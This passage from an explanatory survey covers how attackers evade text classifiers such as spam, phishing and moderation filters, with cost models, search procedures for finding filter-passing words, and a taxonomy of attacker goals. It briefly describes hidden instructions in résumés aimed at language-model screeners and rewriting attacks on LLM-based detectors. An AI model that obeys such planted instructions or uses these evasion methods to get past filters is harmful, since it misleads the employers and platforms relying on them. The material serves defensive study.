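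The model still weakens the common assumption that someone attacking a text classifier wants fluent, natural text that no reader would find odd. A scammer who has to answer every reply may not mind if most readers find the email odd, and may even prefer it. But the model treats the first email as almost free and leaves out spam filters, which can easily learn a story that millions of people recognise at once. The scammer may therefore want wording that most people find absurd but that looks ordinary to a filter.

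The argument also depends on correspondence being expensive. If a language model can write the replies, *C* falls to almost nothing and the scammer can afford to answer everybody. In the example, the plausible email becomes the better choice once a fruitless correspondence costs less than about $3.

Herley adds that an attack with a good average return can still ruin the attacker. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, the attacker has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 without finding a victim, and at that point can't tell whether the plan was bad or they were just unlucky.

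### The cheapest text that passes

The profit formula takes the pass rate as given. Two early papers on spam instead modelled how an attacker would choose changes to the text.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described a game between an attacker and a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Every change to a message has a cost for the attacker, in effort or in lost appeal. The attacker picks the altered message *x*′ that maximises

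*U*(*x*′) − *W*(*x*, *x*′),

where *U* is what the result is worth and *W* is the cost of turning the original *x* into *x*′. This has the same form as the applicant's problem in strategic classification, a decade earlier.

Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 2.0, and a loan advert scores 4.5. The attacker has to lower the score by at least 2.5 and can choose among four changes.

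| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "loan" with "funds" | 1.5 | 3 |
| Replace "free" with "no-fee" | 1.0 | 1 |
| Add "agenda" | 0.8 | 1 |
| Add "minutes" | 0.7 | 1 |

Replacing both words would lower the score by exactly 2.5, which is just enough, at a cost of 4. Keeping "loan" and making the other three changes lowers the score by the same amount and costs only 3. If getting the message through is worth 5 to the attacker, they make those three changes for a net gain of 2. If it is worth only 2, they leave the advert unchanged, even though they could get it past the filter.

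The filter is designed to make the best decisions on average, taking into account how harmful each kind of error is. Dalvi and colleagues have it anticipate the attacker's choice by working out, for each message, which spam the attacker would have disguised in exactly this way. Suppose a combination of words occurs in one legitimate email in 10,000 and one unaltered spam in 100,000. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a message containing it is ten times more likely to be legitimate. But if this combination would be the easiest disguise for 1% of all spam, the odds become about 100 to 1 that the message is spam.

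In experiments on spam, a filter built on this reasoning greatly outperformed one trained as usual. However, the setup assumes that both players know everything about each other, including the attacker's costs, and that the attacker prepares only for the ordinary filter. An attacker who expected the improved filter would choose different changes.

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a separate paper from the good-word experiments, considers an attacker who can only submit messages and see whether they pass. The attacker wants to get a message through while giving up as little as possible, and Lowd and Meek ask how many tests that takes.

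Suppose an attacker has found that a loan advert passes the filter with five extra words. Unknown to the attacker, "Tuesday" lowers the score by 1.5, "attached" by 1.0, "agenda" by 0.8, "minutes" by 0.7 and "thanks" by 0.5. The attacker tries leaving out one word at a time. The advert still passes without "Tuesday", so the attacker drops it. The filter then blocks the advert if "attached", "agenda" or "minutes" is removed, so those words stay, but "thanks" is unnecessary. Three words remain after five tests. Next, the attacker checks whether any discarded word can replace two of them. "Tuesday" can replace "agenda" and "minutes", which leaves two words, and no single word would have been enough.

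For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that a search like this always ends with at most twice as many changes as necessary, provided that every change counts equally against the attacker. This is roughly because if no unused word can replace two used ones, a set less than half the size can't lower the score enough. When features vary continuously instead of being present or absent, the attacker can get as close to the optimal solution as they like. In both cases the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, so it doesn't double with each added feature.

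Polynomial growth can still mean a lot of tests. With 20 words in use and 980 others to choose from, one round of checking every pair of used words against every possible replacement takes up to 186,200 tests. The proof also assumes that the filter stays the same during the search and that its score is a simple sum, so it doesn't cover a filter that is retrained every night or a language model that scores the message as a whole.

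### Cheap changes to a phishing website

Most experiments on evasion report how often an attack works but not what it would cost a criminal. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) starts from that cost. It studies detectors that decide whether a website is a phishing page, using features such as the length of its address and the number of links to other sites. A phisher who gets a page past the detector still earns nothing until a visitor types in a password. Because phishing is cheap and most attempts fail, the researchers thought it unlikely that many phishers would spend heavily on reverse-engineering a detector.

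Apruzzese and colleagues distinguished four places where someone could interfere with a phishing detector: the website itself, the software that turns it into features, the model, and its output. An ordinary phisher controls only the website. Changing the features directly is possible, but it requires access inside the detector and costs much more. They then tested 18 detectors against 12 attacks that required different levels of access.

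The realistic attacks, which needed few resources, lowered detection by 3 to 10%. This drop was statistically significant but much smaller than the near-total failures reported in earlier papers. Some detectors showed no significant drop under the most realistic attacks. The researchers call these detectors immune, but a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small drop.

A drop of a few per cent in a detector's catch rate can greatly increase a phisher's income. If a detector normally catches 95% of phishing pages and a cheap change reduces this by 5%, the share that gets through doubles from 5% to about 10%. The phisher's expected income also doubles if nothing else changes. A more elaborate attack might get many more pages through, but the phisher would have to earn back the cost of breaking into or reconstructing the detector.

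An operator could defend against evasion by removing the features that phishers find easiest to change, but the detector would then have less information about ordinary phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that legitimate pages vastly outnumber phishing pages, so even a one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate can be a serious problem.

### Raising the cost without a better classifier

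An operator can make an attack unprofitable by changing any term in the formula. Account limits, for example, make each attempt more expensive. In Lowd and Meek's good-word experiments, finding the best words against a naive Bayes filter took 61,982 test messages. At $80 per million messages, sending them would cost about $5. If the operator closes every account after ten tests, the same search needs about 6,200 accounts.

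In the early 2010s, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for roughly $5,000, or four cents each. At that price, the search would cost about $260. The researchers then worked with Twitter to recognise accounts that merchants had registered in bulk, and Twitter suspended millions. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts they bought were suspended on arrival. Merchants didn't change their prices, but a buyer now had to pay for ten accounts to get one that worked, so the search would have cost about $2,600. Two weeks later, the share suspended on arrival had fallen to 50%, so the operator has to keep up the effort.

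Limits on senders work in a similar way. During the Storm study, Kanich and colleagues checked a public blacklist of computers that send spam. It eventually listed 81% of the machines that had reported back on their deliveries. Of the machines listed only after they started spamming, half were listed within an hour and a half. Listing didn't stop a machine from spamming, since 77% of the listed machines were on the blacklist before the researchers saw them receive instructions. But most mail providers accepted a smaller share of a machine's spam after it was listed, though at some providers listing made no difference. The blacklist may not explain the whole drop, because providers could also have learned to recognise the messages.

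**Delayed feedback** makes a search slower. An attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next test can run 100 tests in a few minutes if the filter responds immediately. If it responds once a day, the same tests take more than three months, and the operator may have retrained the filter by then. The attacker can run several searches at the same time, but that takes more accounts.

Storm's spam met both kinds of filter. Hotmail refused most of it at the mail server, so the bots could detect the failure. Gmail accepted a significant share and then filed it as junk, which a bot would have reported as a successful delivery. But a careful spammer could open a few Gmail accounts and check where the messages landed. On a social network, silent filtering also leaves honest users guessing which word triggered the filter.

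**Payment controls** reduce the revenue from each response. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam from the message to the website to the bank that took the customer's money. A few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes, but has to persuade a new bank to take the business. When Visa later put pressure on such sellers, one person in the trade complained that some programmes were lucky to get half their payments from certain countries through. In the spammer's example above, losing half the payments turns the $200 profit at a 2% pass rate into a $300 loss and doubles the break-even pass rate to 3.2%.

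Credential thieves don't need a merchant's bank, but they have to get the money out. Herley counts a stolen banking password as a failure unless the thief can make a transfer that the bank can't reverse. To counter scammers who correspond with their victims, he suggests wasting their time with replies from people who will never pay. In the earlier example, 400 such replies would cost the scammer $8,000 and wipe out the profit from the ridiculous email.

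Measures that target profit don't affect harassers, who have nothing to sell. Limits on accounts and attempts do affect them, but they also burden newcomers whose harmless posts the filter keeps blocking by mistake.

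## How does the attacker's goal set the rules of the attack?

An attacker's goal affects how much freedom they have in what they write. A loan fraudster and a harasser may face similar filters, but the fraudster can send any offer to anyone, while the harasser wants to insult a particular person. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five categories by what the attacker is free to submit. Most of their examples concern images, audio or video, but each category has a counterpart in text.

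| Category | Starts from a given text? | What the submitted text must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | Look identical to the original | A website must show the label "Sponsored" but wants ad-blocking software to miss it |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | Keep the content of that text | Someone reposts a censored article with altered spellings |
| Non-suspicious input | No | Look genuine to a person | Someone writes profiles for fake accounts |
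| Content-constrained input | No | Carry the payload | A spammer advertises loans |
| Unconstrained input | No | Only produce the desired result | A student submits an essay that only software will grade |

### What each category demands

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real example of the first category. Attackers usually benefit if nobody notices a change, but they can often succeed even if somebody does. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied that ad-blocking fits the category perfectly. An ad network can't keep trying new adverts until one gets past the ad-blocker, and users shouldn't notice any change to the advert.

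Their own attacks used images and sound, but they also describe how Facebook tried to evade the ad-blocker uBlock, which searched posts for the caption "Sponsored". Facebook kept scrambling the code behind the caption so that uBlock had trouble finding it while users saw nothing unusual. Facebook couldn't drop the label because regulators require adverts to be recognisable.

The loan spammers of February 2026 also made changes that nobody could see, but their attack is content-constrained because the category depends on what the attacker needs rather than the technique. They could have replaced "funding" with another word or written a completely different offer.

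Researchers who work on text also use "imperceptible" in a looser sense. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the idea to changes that preserve only a text's meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, such a change is at best a content-preserving perturbation.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate non-suspicious input with an imagined group of people who are banned from a building and want to get any one member past face-recognition cameras while guards watch. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, uncovered face. Someone who writes profiles for fake accounts can similarly invent any biography that a moderator would believe. A spammer's text, by contrast, may look suspicious as long as it contains the offer. The categories can overlap, since a fake product review must both seem genuine and praise the product.

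### Starting from a given text

These categories differ most in whether the attacker has to start from a given text. Someone who wants to repost a banned article must keep its content, even if the filter recognises most of it. A loan spammer has no original to preserve and can abandon any offer the filter blocks.

Many researchers assume that the attacker starts with an existing text. *RTD-Guard* (2026), for example, presents a detector for attacks that replace words in a text while keeping its meaning similar. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also assumes that the attacker modifies an existing text and keeps its meaning, and it lists spam filters and comment moderation among the possible targets. Requiring the attacker to preserve meaning is reasonable for the person with the article, but stricter than necessary for the spammer.

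An attacker who starts from a given text may still be free to change more than single words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) reports an attack on misinformation detectors built on language models. The attacker had ten attempts and learned only whether each one passed. Rewriting at the level of meaning evaded the detectors 20 to 40% of the time, while changing individual words worked at most 3.9% of the time.

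The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the word-changing methods couldn't work with pass-or-fail answers and had to be run on a substitute model first. But a version of the rewriting attack without repeated rounds of refinement still succeeded 15 to 36% of the time, which suggests that the freedom to rewrite contributed more to the attack's success than the feedback did.

### Accomplices, bystanders, victims and guards

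What an attacker can write also depends on who will read it. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter. The viewers are accomplices and gladly put up with the cropping. Readers of algospeak are accomplices too, so its writers don't need to write fluently or hide what they are doing. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) extends this to anyone who posts an offensive message. The writer only has to get past the filter and convey the offence, so the changes don't need to be hidden.

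A neutral third party neither helps nor resists the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who posts a compromising photograph to humiliate the person in it. With text, the attacker might publish a private letter. Bystanders have little reason to decipher a code, so the content has to be clear to them, but the post doesn't have to look normal.

The target of a fraud has to understand the message and believe it. An odd spelling that a comedian's followers would enjoy could give away a fake letter from a bank. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam and fake news work better, but they rank fluency below getting past the filter and keeping the meaning. Herley's advance-fee scammers may be an exception, since an absurd story can put off people who would never pay, which saves the scammers from answering them.

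A guard is a person trying to stop the attack, such as a moderator or a recruiter who checks the software's shortlist. Text that a guard will read must look ordinary, though it needn't persuade anyone to buy or pay. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers a website where one model classifies posts and another checks them for signs of tampering. If the second model flags a post, a human moderator reads it along with both models' results. There, a visible disguise that helps a post get past the first model could also help the moderator recognise the attack.

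If nobody reads the text, the attacker doesn't have to make it fluent or hide the attack. A student whose essay goes only to a grading program could submit nonsense if the program rewarded it. But if a teacher reads a sample of the essays, the teacher could catch the nonsense, so every student has to allow for theirs being read.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured how altered text affects readers. In the study, 378 adults read film and service reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attack programs that replace words. Participants correctly labelled altered reviews as positive or negative 72% of the time, compared with 89% for untouched reviews. They judged 60% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered. The figure for untouched reviews was 21%, according to Dyrmishi's later summary, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*.

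The loss of meaning would harm any attacker who needs a reader. Depending on the program, it ranged from almost none to so much that readers did little better than guessing. The suspicion would matter if the reader were a victim or a guard, but not an accomplice. Readers were probably more suspicious than they would be in ordinary life, because the questionnaire explained computer-altered text and asked them to identify it. Dyrmishi also notes that the study predates the recent surge in language models, which can produce much more fluent text.

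One message often has several kinds of reader. A harasser may have to write for the target, a group of friends and a moderator at once, or accept that one of them won't respond as hoped.

### From the goal to a threat model

An attacker's options depend on their goal, even when the filter and the email are the same. Suppose a filter blocks an email that offers a business loan. A fraudster who writes to millions of people can send a different offer. A fraudster who wants to deceive the finance director of one company needs an email that fits that company, and repeated attempts would look odd. A licensed lender whose genuine offer was blocked by mistake might have to keep the wording its lawyers approved, so it could change only things the reader wouldn't notice. A rival lender might even want the filter to block the genuine offer.

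People can also have different goals when they post an insult. Someone who wants to get any abuse onto a website can try thousands of insults, while a harasser has to make clear who the insult is about. A victim who quotes the insult in a complaint may need to keep the exact words.

A job applicant has to keep a name, contact details and, if honest, a real work history, and usually gets only one attempt per job.

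The table gives typical conditions for seven goals.

| Goal | Payload | Reader | Access to the classifier | Query budget | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a fraudulent loan to anyone | The offer and a way to reply | Victim | Delivered or blocked, seen from test accounts | Thousands | Profit from the whole campaign |
| Redirect one company's payment | A request and an account number | Victim, perhaps also a colleague who checks | Often none | A few | One payment that the bank can't reverse |
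| Insult a particular person | The insult and who it is about | Target, friends, bystanders | Posted or removed | A few per account | The target or onlookers understand it |
| Share a censored article | The article's content | Accomplices | Visible or removed | A few per account | Number of people who read it before removal |
| Get a job interview | The applicant's details and claims | Recruiter as guard | Usually none | One per job | A place above the cut-off |
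| Get an A from a grading program | None | Absent | A grade, if students may resubmit | One or a few | The grade |
| Get a rival's post removed | Whatever makes the software flag the post | Moderator as guard | Whether the post disappears | A few | The post stays down |

Measuring only how often the label changes would miss most of the last column. For example, a loan offer that reaches the inbox without its telephone number counts as a success by that measure, even though it earns the attacker nothing.

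The query budget depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the cost of a search as

*Tc* + *Fb*,

where *T* is the total number of attempts, *c* is the small cost of each one, *F* is the number that the classifier flags and *b* is the much larger extra cost of getting flagged. In their tests with images, the existing attacks had at least half of their attempts flagged. The one that needed the fewest attempts used 328, of which 244 were flagged. On a platform that closes an account after ten flagged posts, that search would take 25 accounts.

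Debenedetti and colleagues then designed attacks that cut the number of flagged attempts by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed far more attempts in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged attempts are enough to alert a defender. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. Getting caught matters less to a spammer, who can replace a closed test account for a few cents, than to a job applicant, who may lose the only chance at a job if the employer catches them hiding text.

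### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

The attacker's goal also affects how much the defender can learn. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) distinguish between reactive and proactive defenders. A reactive defender studies new attacks after they appear, then retrains the classifier or gives it new features. A proactive defender imagines likely attacks before deploying the classifier, simulates them and fixes the weaknesses they reveal.

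Biggio and colleagues recommend the proactive approach. They expect it to slow the contest between attacker and defender by making each new attack take more time and skill, but not to end it. It is harder than reacting, because the defender has to act before the attacker does, but *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) warns that a purely reactive defence leaves the system open to the next kind of attack.

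How well retraining works against the next attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the last one. Khan and P (2026) tested this in *Antares-Smaug* on Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options. They built defences using some types of attack and tested them on others. A program that cleaned up incoming text reduced the success of the attacks it was built for by 72%, but reduced the success of new sentence attacks by only 27%.

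Retraining Laya on attacked examples cut the success rate of new sentences from 33% to 3%, but the success rate of new changes to individual characters fell only from 25% to 20%. The texts were synthetic and all the models were versions of Laya, so other classifiers may respond differently.

An attacker who needs to send many messages gives a reactive defender more examples to learn from. Suppose a filter can recognise a new disguise after 10,000 examples. A spammer who sends 10 million messages gets only the first 0.1% through before the filter adapts. A fraudster who sends 5,000 messages finishes before the filter can recognise the disguise.

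*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) uses a mathematical model to find when a reactive defence is good enough. In the model, the defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After each attack, the defender sees which route the attacker took and gradually moves money towards it. The paper measures the result by the attacker's return, which is the payoff divided by the cost.

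In the long run, this defence does almost as well as the best fixed plan a defender with complete knowledge of the system could have made in advance. Gradual adjustment is important because if the defender moved the whole budget to the attacker's latest route, the attacker could switch to an undefended one.

The result holds only if no single attack would be catastrophic and the defender can move resources without a penalty. An email provider easily meets the first condition, since letting through some adverts for pills is not catastrophic. A small company that could lose all its cash to one fraudulent invoice does not meet it, so it has to prepare for the first attempt, for example by telephoning suppliers before changing their payment details.

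The model also assumes that the defender sees every attack afterwards. With text, whether this happens depends partly on the reader. Annoyed recipients report spam, and each report gives the provider an example to train on. Accomplices don't want to report a disguised post they enjoyed. If nobody reads the essays, the operator of a grading program may never discover which grades were wrong. A reactive defence therefore works best when readers don't want the attacker's text. An operator who faces accomplices or has no human readers needs to inspect a random sample of accepted texts.

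### What the five categories leave out

Gilmer and colleagues published their taxonomy in 2018, before people were writing instructions to language models that screen text, but such instructions can fit several of its categories. An instruction in plain view is unconstrained input if nobody will read the text. If a recruiter will read a résumé, hiding the instruction can make the résumé a non-suspicious input, because the page looks normal.

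But the taxonomy doesn't distinguish between an applicant who makes a model overrate their experience and one who tells the model to ignore experience, even though more accurate scoring would reliably stop only the first.

Hidden text also lets an attacker give the recruiter one version of a text and the model another. An employer can prevent this by giving the model only what a person would see on the page.

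Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it has become harder to set limits on attacks against language models in general. In older work on images, the attacker had to stay close to a given picture. When the aim is to make a chatbot produce harmful text, any input might work, and people can disagree about whether the output is harmful. Attacks on a language model that judges text are also hard to limit, since an instruction can take almost any form. It is easier to tell whether these attacks succeed, because a researcher can check whether a grade or a ranking has changed.

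The taxonomy also assumes that the attacker writes everything the classifier reads. Khan and P consider attackers who might control part of the text, an option's description, the list of options or the text's encoding. In their tests, adding instructions to an option's description had almost no effect, while sentences in the text itself often changed the decision. An operator therefore needs to know which parts of the input a stranger can edit.

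Attackers can also affect the result for somebody else's text. Tramèr and colleagues showed how a Facebook user could post an altered image that made an ad-blocker mistake another user's neighbouring post for an advert and hide it. The ad-blocker examined a picture of the whole page, so both posts were part of the same input. Similarly, when a model ranks ten résumés together, an instruction in one can affect the other nine applicants.

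Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, but they add that the game may miss something important about the system's security if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. For example, an invoice fraudster who has taken over a supplier's real email account may not need to disguise anything, so making the filter more resistant to altered words would do little to stop the fraud.

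The five categories don't specify how many texts have to get through either. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of fraudulent emails, and a fraudster sends 200 differently worded ones to a company's staff. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one email arrives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 200 identical emails, the chance would stay close to 1%, because the filter would probably treat them all alike. A 1% chance per text can therefore be enough for the fraudster, who may need only one employee to pay, but not for a student trying to fool a grading program with a single essay.

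## What do real attackers actually do?

Someone whose message keeps getting blocked can look for a version that passes in several ways. They can reuse a trick that is already well known, such as misspelling a word. They can search by trial and error, sending variants and keeping the ones that work. If they know the model's internal parameters, they can also compute a gradient, which lists how much the classifier's score *s* would change with a small change to each part of the input:

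(∂*s*/∂*x*₁, …, ∂*s*/∂*x*ₙ)

For a spam filter that adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed tens of thousands of test messages to find the best words to add, while a spammer who had the gradient could pick those words from the list without sending a single test message.

Many papers study attacks that use gradients, but people who run security systems often doubt that criminals use them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument. Its authors include staff at Meta and Norton, and Apruzzese also led the study of low-effort changes to phishing websites. They argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The title goes further than the evidence. In their slides,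 they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The argument also doesn't rule out attackers who optimise by trial and error, without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same procedure as a gradient-based attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. That paper concerns malicious files, but the same is true of text.

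### Facebook's filter, a phishing detector and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then examined three cases from industry.

The first case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The top layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that need many queries, and they don't always use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the outcome is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer may not learn which attempt failed or why. A spammer whose wording fools the last model still has to get past the layers above it. This case is the closest to text, but the published description covers the system's structure and gives no examples of what spammers wrote.

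In the second case, a security company used deep learning to recognise phishing sites by their appearance. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and this explains most of the uncertainty. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small subset of the rest, and the companion website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of these pages.

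Two researchers tried to infer how each page had confused the detector. They noted an unusual style for the company's name on 25 pages, a blurry logo on 23 and cropping on 20. Another 16 had no company name, and 6 disguised the words "Log in". Most of these changes affect how a page looks, so they are weak evidence of how criminals alter sentences. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, such tactics require few resources and are decades old, but still work against modern detectors.

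The 100 pages are weaker evidence against optimised attacks than they seem. They came from pages the detector was unsure about, so they exclude any page it confidently accepted. If 3% of all such pages came from optimised attacks, even a random sample of 100 would have a 5% chance of including none. The researchers also might not have recognised an optimised attack, because a blurry logo looks the same whether the phisher guessed how much to blur it or tested a hundred degrees of blur.

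The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. A criminal would probably prefer the faster solution, unless each query risked losing an account. Since the contestants weren't criminals, the contest shows what experts can do without optimisation, but not what attackers choose to do.

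Academic papers usually count queries but not the time people spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included labour. According to a comment on a poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, optimising an adversarial example is cheap for a criminal compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable mark in common.

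### Do people notice the alterations?

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 adults in the United States. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand, and rated how legitimate they looked. Seven pages were genuine and eight were phishing. Half of the participants saw eight unaltered phishing pages. The other half saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four from the 100 real pages described above.

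| Phishing page | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
| Extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Password shown as it is typed | 56% |
| Typing errors in the text | 85% |
| Real page that had troubled the company's detector | 63% |

People noticed altered text much more often than altered pictures. Of the 93 comments analysed on pages with typing errors, 69 mentioned the errors. Only 3 of the 89 comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background.

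These figures show how much a disguise can reduce the number of people a phishing page fools. An unaltered page fooled 49% of participants, and one with typing errors fooled 15%. A phisher who adds such errors therefore has to get more than three times as many pages past the detector to fool the same number of people. Changing the background would lose the phisher almost no victims. For text, this supports the distinction between victims, who may take an odd spelling as a warning, and accomplices, who don't mind it.

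Participants also recognised the real phishing pages more often than the unaltered ones, a statistically significant difference. The study can't show whether the phishers' evasive changes gave the pages away, because the researchers had no versions of those pages without the changes. The pages may just have been badly made. When commenting on them, participants mentioned problems with the text more than twice as often as problems with the logo, although many of the inferred tricks involved the logo.

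Real victims would probably notice less than the study's participants, because the researchers told participants that the task was to detect phishing, which makes people more suspicious. But the screenshots left out the web address, and seeing it might have helped some participants. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* argues that researchers should always test altered pages on people as well as on detectors, and compare them with unaltered ones.

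### What access do attackers have?

To compute a gradient, an attacker needs the parameters of the model or of a similar one. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems to find out how often outsiders have such access. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could submit inputs and see the results, but not the model or its training data. A quarter (25.1%) said outsiders had no access at all. Another quarter did not answer every question.

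Only 4.1% of respondents described systems where outsiders can both submit inputs and inspect the model, the conditions for white-box evasion. The share rose to 34.6% when outsiders only had to be able to submit inputs. Grosse and colleagues also asked how many inputs an outsider could submit and compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Inputs an outsider can submit | Practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
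|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few practitioners set a limit in that range. Systems tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 500 queries would fail on a system that allows very few, and an attacker facing no limit wouldn't need to keep the number that low.

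The survey covered many kinds of AI systems, from healthcare to cars, and the averages probably don't fit public-facing text classifiers. Outsiders can nearly always submit text to these classifiers, for example by sending an email or posting a comment on a social network, but they may not get a reliable answer back, as with Facebook's system. The practitioners also reported what they believed about their own systems, and those beliefs could be wrong.

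The 4.1% may understate how much a capable attacker could learn. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they adapted someone else's models. If the original model is public, an attacker can compute gradients on it and hope the results transfer to the adapted one. The researchers also did not invite people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey offers little evidence about language models that employers or schools simply prompt to judge a text.

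Published success rates against black-box systems may also be too optimistic. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found them less effective than earlier papers had suggested. Those papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Eight alleged real-world attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined attacks that others had presented as practical or real. They took most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and added some from well-known papers. Eight cases remained after they excluded those with no independent source and those carried out entirely by hand.

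| Case | What the attack involved | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Email | People who reported it to the company |
| Copying a translation service | Text | Academics |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google | Search results | Microsoft, according to Google |
| Cylance's antivirus software | Program files | People who reported it to the company |
| A face-recognition company's exposed data | Photographs and code | People who reported the leak |
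| A sticker on a hat | Faces | Academics |
| Speaker verification | Sound | Academics |
| Invoices to a Chinese tax office | Faces | Criminals, who obtained $77 million |

The tax fraud is the only case with a clear criminal profit, and it relied on stolen photographs and faked video. Proofpoint's email filter is the only text classifier among these cases that somebody tried to evade. They noticed that Proofpoint's product added information to each email, used this information to build a copy of the filter, and found messages that fooled the copy and then the original. The technique is serious, but Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked.

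In the Cylance case, the attackers found strings of characters that the software associated with trusted programs and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the 2005 good-word attack on spam filters. They consider it one of the few cases in which a more robust model was necessary, because anyone could buy the product and study it.

Their general conclusion is that most companies don't need robust models, which are expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They support it with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors are equally costly, its error rate is

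(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*.

Suppose a standard model has accuracy *A* on ordinary inputs and fails on every attack, and attacks make up a fraction *p* of inputs. Its overall error rate is 1 − *A* + *Ap*. A robust model that loses *z* in accuracy, but is equally accurate on attacks and ordinary inputs, has an error rate of 1 − *A* + *z*. The two error rates are equal when *z* = *Ap*. If *A* is 95% and *p* is 1%, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

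This calculation can give a very different answer for a spam filter. Suppose half of all incoming email is spam and a fifth of that spam contains disguised words, as at Hotmail in 2004. Attacks then make up 10% of inputs. The operator could accept a loss of up to 9.5 points if every disguise works, but only 0.5 points if one in ten does. Raff and colleagues did not measure how often attacks happen or how often they succeed, and they say that the values they assign to different kinds of attack reflect their own judgement.

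Their ratings also limit the conclusion. They call evasion by an attacker with limited or no knowledge of the model "realistic", and describe a robust model as an important defence against it. A filter that reads messages from strangers normally faces this kind of attacker. They recommend robust models for banks, governments and some software suppliers. For most companies, they prefer measures such as requiring users to sign up with a credit card, updating the model and checking a random sample of decisions. These measures make sense for text filters whether or not the operator also improves the model.

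Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out by hand, which are most of what spammers, harassers and job applicants do to text classifiers. Their review is evidence that documented attacks using machine learning are rare, but it can't show whether attacks on text classifiers are rare in general.

### Instructions to AI systems on the web

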